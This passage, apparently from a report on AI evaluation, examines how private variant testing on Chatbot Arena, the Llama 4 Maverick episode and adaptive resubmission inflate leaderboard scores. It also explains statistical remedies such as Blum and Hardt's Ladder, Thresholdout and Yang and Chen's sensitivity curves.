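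Hiding the failed versions does little harm to a buyer who only wants to know how good the released one is, but it misleads people who use the rating to judge the company. A company that reaches 1,450 on its first attempt is probably stronger than one that reaches it once in 27 attempts.

### The private variants before Llama 4

Most of the public evidence on private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which audited 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, using about 2 million battles. Most of those battles came from data released by Arena, which leaves out private variants. To find the variants, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company.

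The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta, all in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's board for questions about images, bringing its total to 43. The startup Reka had one active variant, and no academic lab had any. Some attributions may be mistaken because models can misidentify their makers. The three-month study period also covered the run-up to a Meta launch, and the researchers think they may have undercounted variants from companies that released less in that period.

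Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on Arena. The study grew out of Cohere's complaint that Arena was showing its Aya Expanse model too rarely. When they raised this with Arena in November 2024, they learned that some providers were testing several variants at once. They had also noticed how quickly the top-ranked model could change. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took first place a day later. Developing a new model takes more than a week, so Google had probably been testing more than one.

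Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of private testing by generating battles for a family of variants whose true ratings averaged 1,200 and fitting ratings to the results. With 20 variants, the best measured rating was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. The best of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies the measured ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Unless the simulated variants had very few votes, most of that spread came from real differences between variants that the researchers assumed. In a second simulation, a weaker family of models that could test several variants overtook a stronger family that could enter only one.

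They also ran the experiment on Arena itself, submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, in March 2025 without telling Arena that the two were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of roughly ±21 points. Two identical entries with margins that wide differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A developer who always kept the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average.

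They then tested two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists for release in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Based on the published margins, the interval for the 38-point gap runs from about 4 to 72 points, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, by an uncertain amount. Two pairs of models are a small sample, but they show how far a developer could move up the board by choosing between finalists it already considered about equally good.

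### Unequal shares of the data

Developers also get data from these tests. A company that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Testing more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

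Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the battles its models had played. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Stanford, Princeton, UC Berkeley and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had 29.7% in total. Another 41 models that the researchers classed as fully open-source had 8.9%. Much of the gap came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's never passed 3.3%.

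Retiring models widened the gap in data shares. Arena's code listed 47 retired models, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the open-weight ones and 89% of the fully open-source ones. The rates differ less than the data shares do, so retirement probably contributes less to the gap than sampling does.

Singh and colleagues also simulated what happens to the ratings when a retired model's votes go out of date. Four models with different strengths met in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. In another simulation with seven models, letting each meet only a few of the others put the lower four in the wrong order. The researchers chose the win rates and pairings, so these simulations show that the problem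 can occur, but not how large it is on Arena.

To measure how much Arena conversations help as training data, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times with the same settings. The conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest was a general mixture. The researchers tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

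| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The last win rate is 26.4 percentage points higher than the first, a relative increase of 112% and a gain of about 200 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly, so the improvement did not carry over to general knowledge.

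Old prompts help with new ones because many prompts recur. In about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025, roughly a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word in January. However, the experiment measures the value of Arena data to a small model that had none, and a large company with plenty of chat data of its own would probably gain much less.

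### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, promoted the mid-sized model, Maverick, by citing the Arena score of 1,417 earned by "an experimental chat version". That score ranked second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), but developers could download only a different version of the model.

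Testers soon reported that the downloadable Maverick was much worse than the experimental version on Arena. On 8 April Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. It dropped to fifth in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. When Arena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd.

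Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

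Luck can't explain a fall from second to 32nd. New votes would not have exposed the problem, because they would have gone to the same experimental version. Readers needed a guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one they could download, and Arena's current rules come close to providing it. A developer whose model is listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

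### Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out three weeks later, at the end of April 2025. Arena first answered on social media that its policy already stopped providers from reporting only their highest score, because "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this response disappointing and was right that it misses the point. If a developer releases whichever version scored highest, Arena still publishes only the highest score.

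A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, makes a better case. Its main statistical argument is that the gain from luck shrinks towards zero as new users vote. Arena calculates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each initially adds about 11 points. The expected-maximum formula gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so Arena's figure is reasonable for luck alone. At the current minimum of 1,000 votes, the formula gives 25. Arena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

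Arena also disputed several of the paper's facts:

| Claim in the paper | Arena's objection | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Open models have 8.8% of the data | The share is 40.9%, because the paper left out open-weight models such as Llama | The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together |
| Private testing can add over 100 points | The figure comes from bell curves with an arbitrary spread | The revised simulation gives about 50 points for 20 variants, though a summary box still has about 100 for 10 |
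| Identical models get different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap | Arena is right about the noise, but a developer can still keep the luckier copy |
| Arena data brings a 112% gain | ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes | The gain is real on ArenaHard, and nobody has measured it on Arena |

Singh and colleagues defend the 112% figure by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's human rankings. That correlation holds across models trained in many different ways. It may be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena's prompts, so it doesn't show how much their ratings would rise.

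The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favoured large companies. Arena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But Cohere's tests came after it had found out about the practice, and some were experiments for the paper. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one had not. The opportunity seems to have been open to anyone who knew to ask, but most academic labs apparently didn't know about it.

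Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, and said it does so for the sake of users. That is a fair reason, but the practice lets companies with leading models collect more data.

The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the 2025 NeurIPS conference repeats the main claims about selective disclosure, unequal data and the 112% gain. Its abstract no longer names Meta, and instead refers to a provider that tested 27 private variants "before making one model public at the second position".

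### What the "preliminary" label removes

LMArena's first remedy, in its *Leaderboard Policy*, applied only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The model's score was then "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes after release. If a developer had tested exactly 10 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, luck would have added about 17 points to the best score, which would have carried no warning.

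On 18 September 2025 Arena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for every model it tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. The label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena doesn't say how many that is. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) keeps the rule.

The label deals only with luck, and it works gradually. If Arena combines old and new votes, the luck that remains is roughly

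remaining luck = original luck × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

The lucky 22-point gain from picking the best of 27 versions shrinks to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 after 10,000. A score is therefore most inflated on launch day, when a company is most likely to advertise it. Arena could remove all of this gain immediately by discarding the votes from before the release. With 2,000 new votes, the margin of error would then be ±15 points instead of ±12, which seems acceptable.

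Fresh votes preserve any real gain from picking a better version, as they should, but they provide no information about the rejected versions. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every version's score permanently and to cap the number of versions, for example at three. With three equally good versions, luck adds about 9 points after 1,000 votes instead of 22. The example in their summary limits only how many versions a provider can test at once, so a developer could still test 27 in nine rounds of three. Elsewhere in the paper they propose a limit for each model launch, which is harder to evade.

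Arena has adopted some of their other advice. The amended *Chatbot Arena Policy* from LMArena states that all providers may test multiple variants, and since 15 June 2025 Arena has kept a public list of retired models. It has not agreed to a cap or to publishing private scores. It has always listed only models the public can use, and a requirement to publish every score might lead companies to stop offering previews, which Arena's users enjoy. Arena could more easily accept Willison's suggestion of a footnote beside each top score giving the number of variants the developer tested, ideally with their scores.

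### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Readers rarely learn how many versions a developer tested privately, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. This number depends on how similar the versions are. If they are near copies that get the same questions right, testing many of them gives the developer few extra chances of a lucky score.

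The calculation starts with the lead divided by its standard error, written z. A lead of at least 1.645 standard errors passes an ordinary 5% test, because a model that was only as good as its rival would lead by that much less than 5% of the time. Now suppose that the developer tested k versions, all exactly as good as the rival, and published the best. Yang and Chen prove that this is the worst case if none of the versions is truly better. The chance that the best one leads by at least z is

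p = average over H of [ 1 − Φ( (z − √r × H) / √(1 − r) )^k ]

Here H is a standard normal draw that stands for the luck all the versions share, and Φ, as before, is the chance that such a draw falls below a given value. For a given H, the expression inside Φ is how lucky a version would have to be on its own account to reach a lead of z. Raising Φ to the power k gives the chance that none of the versions reaches it. The remaining quantity, r, measures how strongly the versions' leads move together:

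r = 1 − (1 − w) / (2 × (1 − b))

where w is the correlation between the scores of two versions, and b is the correlation between a version's score and the rival's. Even if w and b are both zero, r is one-half, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score.

The calculation increases k until p exceeds 5%. The last k before that is the largest number of hidden versions for which the lead still holds. Repeating the calculation for different values of w gives a sensitivity curve.

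On the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a task-based board run by the AI platform Hugging Face, the leader was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its rival. A single version that was no better than the rival would have a 0.45% chance of such a lead. If we assume nothing about how alike the versions are, k versions have at most k times that chance (the Bonferroni correction). This bound is just under 5% for 11 versions and over 5% for 12. If every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.56, up to 17 versions stay under 5%. The lead would therefore be convincing if the developer had tested 17 such versions, but not if it had tested 27, the number that Meta tried on Arena. These calculations don't estimate how many versions the developer tested.

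| Lowest correlation between any two versions | Hidden versions the lead survives | After allowing for estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is stricter because an auditor has to estimate the lead's standard error and the correlation with the rival from the winner's own results, which luck may also have affected. By this standard, a lead survives 27 hidden versions only if every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.849. Yang and Chen examined 12 groups of related public models, and the lowest correlation between any two models in the most similar group was 0.792.

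The curve uses the lowest correlation in the family instead of the average, because one unusual version among many near copies gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score. When a lead survives, we can conclude that at least one of the developer's versions beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one. With the same threshold, the overall chance of endorsing a published model that is no better than the rival still stays below 5%.

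### Most leads fail before any correction

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of models from different providers that were adjacent in the original Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even under the ordinary test, which ignores hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. For these 391 pairs, the number of versions tested doesn't matter, because the published results can't show which model is better.

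The other three leads were those of the top three models. The table also includes two leads from a later version of the board, and the last two columns assume 27 hidden versions.

| Board and rank | Lead in standard errors | Passes the ordinary test | Survives with no assumption about correlation | Survives if the correlation is at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1st | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
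| Original, 2nd | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Formula does not apply |
| Original, 3rd | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Later, 1st | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
| Later, 4th | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The formula fails for the original board's second-placed model because that model is too highly correlated with its rival (0.87). The Bonferroni correction still works there, and the lead passes it. The figure of 27 versions comes from Arena, and nobody has shown that a developer tested that many for this board, so a "No" in the table is not evidence of cheating.

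To check the method, Yang and Chen took families of models whose scores were all public, pretended that only the winner was visible, and repeatedly simulated choosing the best version. The formula was cautious in all 12 families from the leaderboard. It failed in one of 18 further tests with models they had trained themselves, where some versions had become much worse at arithmetic and the versions' scores no longer varied by similar amounts. A stricter version of the formula fixed that case.

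### Why the correlation must match the ranked score

The easiest way to measure how alike two versions are is to pool all the test questions and check how often the versions get the same ones right. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on different data and found a typical correlation of 0.90 with this method. The correlation was 0.46 for the score that the leaderboard would rank.

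The two figures differ because the ranked score averages benchmarks of very different sizes. In this experiment it was the plain average of accuracy on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems. The two benchmarks count equally, but accuracy on a small set of questions varies more by chance, so GSM8K produced 91% of the random variation in the score with under 9% of the questions. The versions mostly agreed on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.94, but agreed much less on GSM8K, where it was 0.40. Pooling the questions gives a figure close to the one for MMLU, whereas most of the luck in the ranked score comes from GSM8K.

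Using the wrong figure would change the conclusion about the original board's leader. If its hidden versions were as similar as the pooled figure suggests, its lead would hold even with well over 100 of them, on the simpler calculation. With a figure of 0.46, its lead would hold only if there were fewer than 17.

The correlation of 0.46 is based on the assumption that another test would draw new questions from the same MMLU subjects. When Yang and Chen also let the mix of subjects vary, whole subjects at a time, MMLU contributed most of the random variation and the correlation rose to 0.92. Both figures are valid, so an auditor has to decide whether readers care about the same subjects or a wider range of knowledge.

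Arena differs because its private variants are judged by different voters on different prompts. In a public set of 135,632 battles, Yang and Chen found that rating errors for models from the same company were almost uncorrelated. Each hidden version therefore gives its developer a nearly independent chance of a lucky score, as in the 22-point example. The leader in that dataset was 2.47 standard errors ahead, which passes the ordinary significance test but not one that accounts for 27 hidden versions. The experimental Llama 4 was in the top ten with a lead of only 1.0 standard errors, which fails even the ordinary test.

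Yang and Chen recommend that operators ask each developer how many versions it tested and publish the sensitivity curve beside the score. An operator that has every version's results could use a smaller correction, because it would know how alike the versions were instead of having to assume the worst. Operators would also need to know whether the developer fixed its list of versions before seeing any scores, because the method's guarantee doesn't hold if the developer designed later versions in response to earlier results.

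## Learning from the leaderboard's own scores

Most developers use earlier scores to design each submission. If a change raises the score, they keep it and try another like it. Adaptive submissions like these are a normal way to improve a model, but they make scores on a fixed test less reliable. Developers learn a little about the test's questions from each score, and after enough rounds a model can fit those questions without getting better at anything else.

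### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a developer picks k models before seeing any scores and runs them all on one test of n questions. The test is fair to every model, because none of them depends on which questions the operator drew. Each score still misses the model's true accuracy by a random amount, and the largest miss tends to grow with k. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, limit it with a standard formula that adds up the chance of a large error for each model:

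chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 questions and a 5% chance of failure, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 100 models and 3.0 for a million. Because ε grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k, the number of models, one test can be used to score a very long list of models.

### How feedback breaks the guarantee

Blum and Hardt's best-known example shows how a developer can climb a leaderboard without reading the questions. It uses a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, on which a random guess is right half the time.

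1. The developer submits 100 lists of random answers. Each list scores about 50%, give or take half a point.
2. The developer keeps every list that scored above 50% and flips all the answers in the others, so a list that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%.
3. For each question, the developer takes the answer that most of the 100 lists now give, and submits the result.

After the second step, the lists score 50.4% on average. Their mistakes are mostly unrelated, so their majority answer is right more often than any single list, and the final submission scores about 53.2%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the scores gave the developer no information about questions outside the test.

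In Blum and Hardt's version, the developer throws away the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them. This uses half as many lists and gives about 52.3%. The flipping version comes from code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

The false gain in the flipping version is roughly

gain ≈ 0.32 × √(k / n)

so four times as many submissions double it. The table compares it with the luck of the best random list, on the same 10,000 questions.

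| Random lists submitted | Best score among the lists | Score of the majority submission | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The random lists are models chosen in advance, so their scores stay within the limits of the first formula. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, and this adaptive step pushes its score beyond those limits.

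Rounding the scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt prove that the method works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For the 4,000 questions in their simulation, that is 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle's rounding was much finer, to five decimal places.

An honest team can make a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose it tests ten settings that make no real difference, but each shifts the score by a typical 0.5 points through luck. If the team submits ten versions with one change each and reports the best, its score will be about 0.8 points too high. If it instead keeps every change that raises the score, and the shifts add up, its score will be about 2 points too high.

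### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which limits how much each score reveals. The operator first chooses a margin, written η, and then handles each submission in the same way:

1. Score the submission privately on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the best one shown so far by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and show it.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

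With a margin of one point, the leaderboard would display 70, 70, 71 and 71 for successive submissions that score 70.2%, 70.8%, 71.3% and 69.0%. When the displayed score doesn't change, the developer can't tell whether the new submission was slightly better or much worse.

The Ladder aims for a small leaderboard error, which is the largest gap, over time, between the best score shown and the true performance of the best model submitted so far. It gives up on reporting an accurate score for every submission. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the leaderboard error is very likely to be at most

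constant × ( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, even if the developer uses every score to plan the next step.

The proof counts the models that the developer could possibly submit. Assume that the developer follows a fixed plan, so that the scores shown so far determine the next submission. Because the Ladder usually repeats the old score, anyone can reconstruct the whole history from the moments when the score rose and the value it rose to. Each rise is at least η and the score can't pass 100%, so there are at most about 1/η rises. Each one has at most k possible moments and about 1/η possible values, and the number of possible histories is at most

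(4k / η)^(1/η + 2)

The developer's plan therefore contains at most that many models, and in principle someone could list them all before the test starts. The formula for models chosen in advance applies to this longer list and gives an error from luck of about √( log(k/η) / (ηn) ). The margin can add another η. Reducing the margin lets the displayed score rise more times, which increases the error from luck, while increasing it makes the displayed score coarser. The two errors balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which gives the bound.

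In practice the guarantee is weak. For 10,000 questions and 100 submissions, the theorem works best with a margin of about five points, and even then it only bounds the leaderboard error at 15 points with 95% probability. The majority trick gains only 3 points with that many submissions. The guarantee becomes useful with many more submissions, because the error bound is still only about 19 points at a million submissions, whereas the majority trick already gains 29 points with 10,000.

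Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates the margin from the submissions' results. A new submission must lead the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between their question-by-question results. If two submissions disagree on 4% of 10,000 questions, the margin is 0.2 points. This version has no proven bound, but it resisted the majority trick in their simulation, even after they adapted the trick to use only the lists that raised the displayed score. Random lists soon stop beating the best score, so the developer learns nothing more from them.

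They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition through this version, and only a few places in the top ten changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases, but not how much it would help when entrants exploit the leaderboard's scores.

### Adding noise

Hardt's 2017 paper improves the bound with the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to the comparison with the previous best score and to each new score it displays. The error bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 questions, and ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 4.6 points to 2.5. No method can do better than about n^(−1/2), or 1 point, because that much error remains even for models chosen in advance.

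The same paper describes an attack that works on the original Ladder. Ordinary random lists soon stop raising the score, but a developer who knows the answers to some easy questions can use them to push each new list just above the last. The Ladder then keeps giving feedback, and the developer can combine the lists as before. Hardt proves that any leaderboard whose updates closely follow the actual score has this weakness and so can't beat the n^(−1/3) rate.

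In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n neutralised most of the attack. That is 3 points for a test of 10,000 questions, but more than 13 points for one of 500, such as SWE-bench Verified. Noise that large would hide every difference between the leading models on SWE-bench Verified, so on a small test it would do more harm than the attack.

### The reusable holdout and its limits

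The Ladder grew out of earlier work in adaptive data analysis, the study of how to draw valid conclusions when each analysis depends on the results of previous ones. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe the reusable holdout, which relies on differential privacy, a property originally used to protect people's records. An algorithm has this property if changing any one data point barely changes the probability of each possible output. If no single question in a test has much influence on the scores, a developer can't learn much about the quirks of that test.

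Their algorithm, Thresholdout, gives the analyst full access to a training set but only indirect access to the holdout. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the two figures agree to within a threshold plus random noise, the algorithm returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they disagree, it returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Because only models that have overfitted use up the budget, the number of questions it can answer may be exponential in the size of the holdout.

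Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with no pattern to find. They generated 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 for the holdout, each with 10,000 variables and a random label. Their simulated analyst chose variables that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With up to 500 variables, the classifier scored more than 63% on an ordinary holdout, though its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, but its answers could be off by as much as its 4-point threshold. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

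The reusable holdout would be hard to use for a language model leaderboard because it requires comparing against accuracy on a training set, and companies rarely reveal their training data. Hardt (2015) also says in *The reusable holdout*, a post introducing the method, that the Ladder gives better accuracy for leaderboards.

A simple algorithm that adds noise to each answer can accurately answer about n² adaptive questions with n data points. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer every question when there are more than about n³, assuming that secure encryption is possible. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which matches the simple algorithm. If each data point has at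 least about n² features, the limit holds for every algorithm and doesn't depend on the encryption assumption.

Hardt and Ullman's proof uses fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw introduced to trace pirated copies of digital content to the buyers who leaked them. In the proof, an analyst asks roughly n² carefully designed questions, and the pattern of accurate answers reveals one of the data points. The analyst leaves that point out of later questions and repeats the process until it has identified nearly all the points. It can then ask a question on which the remaining data are unrepresentative. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't guarantee an accurate score for every submission.

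In *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis*, Elder (2017) objects that these proofs unrealistically assume the analyst knows the true distribution of the data while the algorithm doesn't. A competitor who knew the distribution would have no need to compete. Elder instead gives both sides the same prior knowledge. Even then, on one specially built problem, a large family of methods stays accurate only up to about n⁴ questions. So adaptive analysis may be easier in practice than the n² limit suggests, but Elder didn't show that it is as safe as choosing models in advance.

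### The Ladder on medical data

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, tested the Ladder on much smaller datasets. They used data from an Alzheimer's challenge in which competitors predicted patients' scores on a mental-state examination from brain scans. The data covered 628 people, split roughly equally between training, the public leaderboard and the final test. The researchers shuffled the examination scores so that the scans could not predict them and any apparent success would be overfitting.

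The first attack submitted a separate model for each of 300 scan measurements, then combined the measurements whose models scored best on the leaderboard. It badly overfitted a leaderboard that showed every score, but had little effect on the Ladder.

A second attack defeated the Ladder. Whenever the displayed score rises, the attacker knows that the latest measurement fits the holdout better than the earlier ones. The attacker takes the measurement behind the last rise, combines it with each of the others in turn, finds the last rise among those combinations, and repeats. On simulated data with 120 cases, about 40 of them on the leaderboard, ten rounds brought the prediction error down to about 0.4, although the best anyone could really expect was 1. This took almost 10,000 submissions, far more than a normal competition allows.

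Chaibub Neto and colleagues' remedy, LadderBoot, adds noise to each displayed score by averaging a few bootstrap resamples of the holdout results. With 10 resamples the last rise was hard to find, but with 100 or 1,000 the average varied too little to hide it. An attacker can also average out the noise by submitting the same model many times, so they advise operators to reject duplicates and still limit submissions. They suggest that a limit of 3 submissions per competitor might safely rise to 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot, but these figures are illustrations, not test results.

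### Little overfitting on Kaggle

Such attacks are possible, but ordinary competitors seem to do little damage. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Among those scored on accuracy, a competition on predicting voting outcomes had the most submissions, 35,247, and its public test had 249,344 cases. If one person had used that many submissions for the majority trick on a yes/no test of that size, the score would have been about 12 points too high. But even the top 10% of actual submissions did about as well on the private data as on the public data.

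In two of the other large competitions, the top submissions' public and private scores differed by about a point, with the public score higher in one and lower in the other. In 5 of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, the average public score was well above the private one, but each of the five had an unusual test. For example, one had a public test of only 90 cases, and another took about 4,000 cases from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. They found signs of mild overfitting, since the gaps between top submissions' public and private scores were often larger than chance would produce. But the gaps were usually under one point and didn't change which submissions ranked near the top.

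One explanation is that careful developers use the holdout only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, which Blum and Hardt point out is in effect the Ladder algorithm. Roelofs and colleagues also cite theoretical work on model similarity and on tests with many possible answers. If competitors' models make mostly the same mistakes, thousands of submissions give them far fewer chances of a lucky score than thousands of independent models would. A test with many possible answers reveals less, because a developer who learns that an answer is wrong still doesn't know which one is right.

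Kaggle also limits how often competitors can submit, and overfitting the public leaderboard doesn't help a team win, because only the final test decides the winner. A permanent leaderboard for language models has no final test, so the public score is the final result.

### What is different about language models

The Ladder works only if the operator controls the scores, and few language-model benchmarks meet that condition. If the tasks and answers are public, a developer can run the test privately as many times as it likes, and nobody outside the company knows how many. The answers may also end up in the model's training data, and the model can then do well without any feedback from the leaderboard. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect whether its projects were in the models' training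 data.

Hiding the test should prevent both problems, but Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks in how far they had saturated. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart because their scores have bunched together near its ceiling. The study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 60 text benchmarks. For each one, the researchers took the gap between the first and fifth scores, divided it by its standard error to get R, and calculated

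saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means that noise could easily explain the differences between the top five. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

The comparison between public and private tests is weak, however, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the overall rate of 48%, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four had saturated, so even that result would have been only modest evidence that secrecy helps. The study gives no reason to think secrecy helps, but its sample is too small to rule it out.

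The index also measures something other than overfitting, because scores bunch together both when developers all tune their models to the same test and when the models have all mastered the task. The researchers acknowledge this and consider saturation good news when a valid test has become easy. A private test could prevent cheating completely and still saturate as fast as a public one.

The index also depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced each test's size with its square root, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If the first and fifth models score 90% and 87% on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.64, which they class as moderate saturation. With the true number of questions, the standard error is ten times smaller and the index is practically zero. When they recalculated the index with full test sizes,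 only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in their analysis. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because they have smaller standard errors, which lower the index. The researchers recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates with new questions, and rules set in advance for retiring a benchmark. New questions would also help with adaptive overfitting, because what developers learned about the old ones would become less useful.

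Hardt has become more critical of benchmarks since his early work on the Ladder. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he called them "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In his book on benchmarks, he argues that their main scientific contribution is ranking models, not evaluating any one model. If he is right, test-set reuse does less harm than inflated scores suggest, provided that it raises the scores of all the leading models by about the same amount. Equal inflation seems more likely on Kaggle, where competitors face the same submission rules, than among AI companies, which may test their models very different numbers of times.

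### What carries over to arenas

An arena avoids strict adaptive overfitting because each model gets its own battles. If a developer tests 27 private variants on Arena, the votes on the first don't help predict which prompts and voters the second will get. The error in the second variant's score is therefore independent of the error in the first's, even if the developer designed the second in response to the first's score. Choosing the best variant still inflates the rating, but by about as much as if the developer had designed all 27 in advance.

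Scoring each variant on fresh votes requires many votes. Dwork and colleagues note that if every adaptive question uses fresh data, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions. At 1,000 votes each, 27 variants need 27,000 votes, while a fixed test could score them all on the same items.

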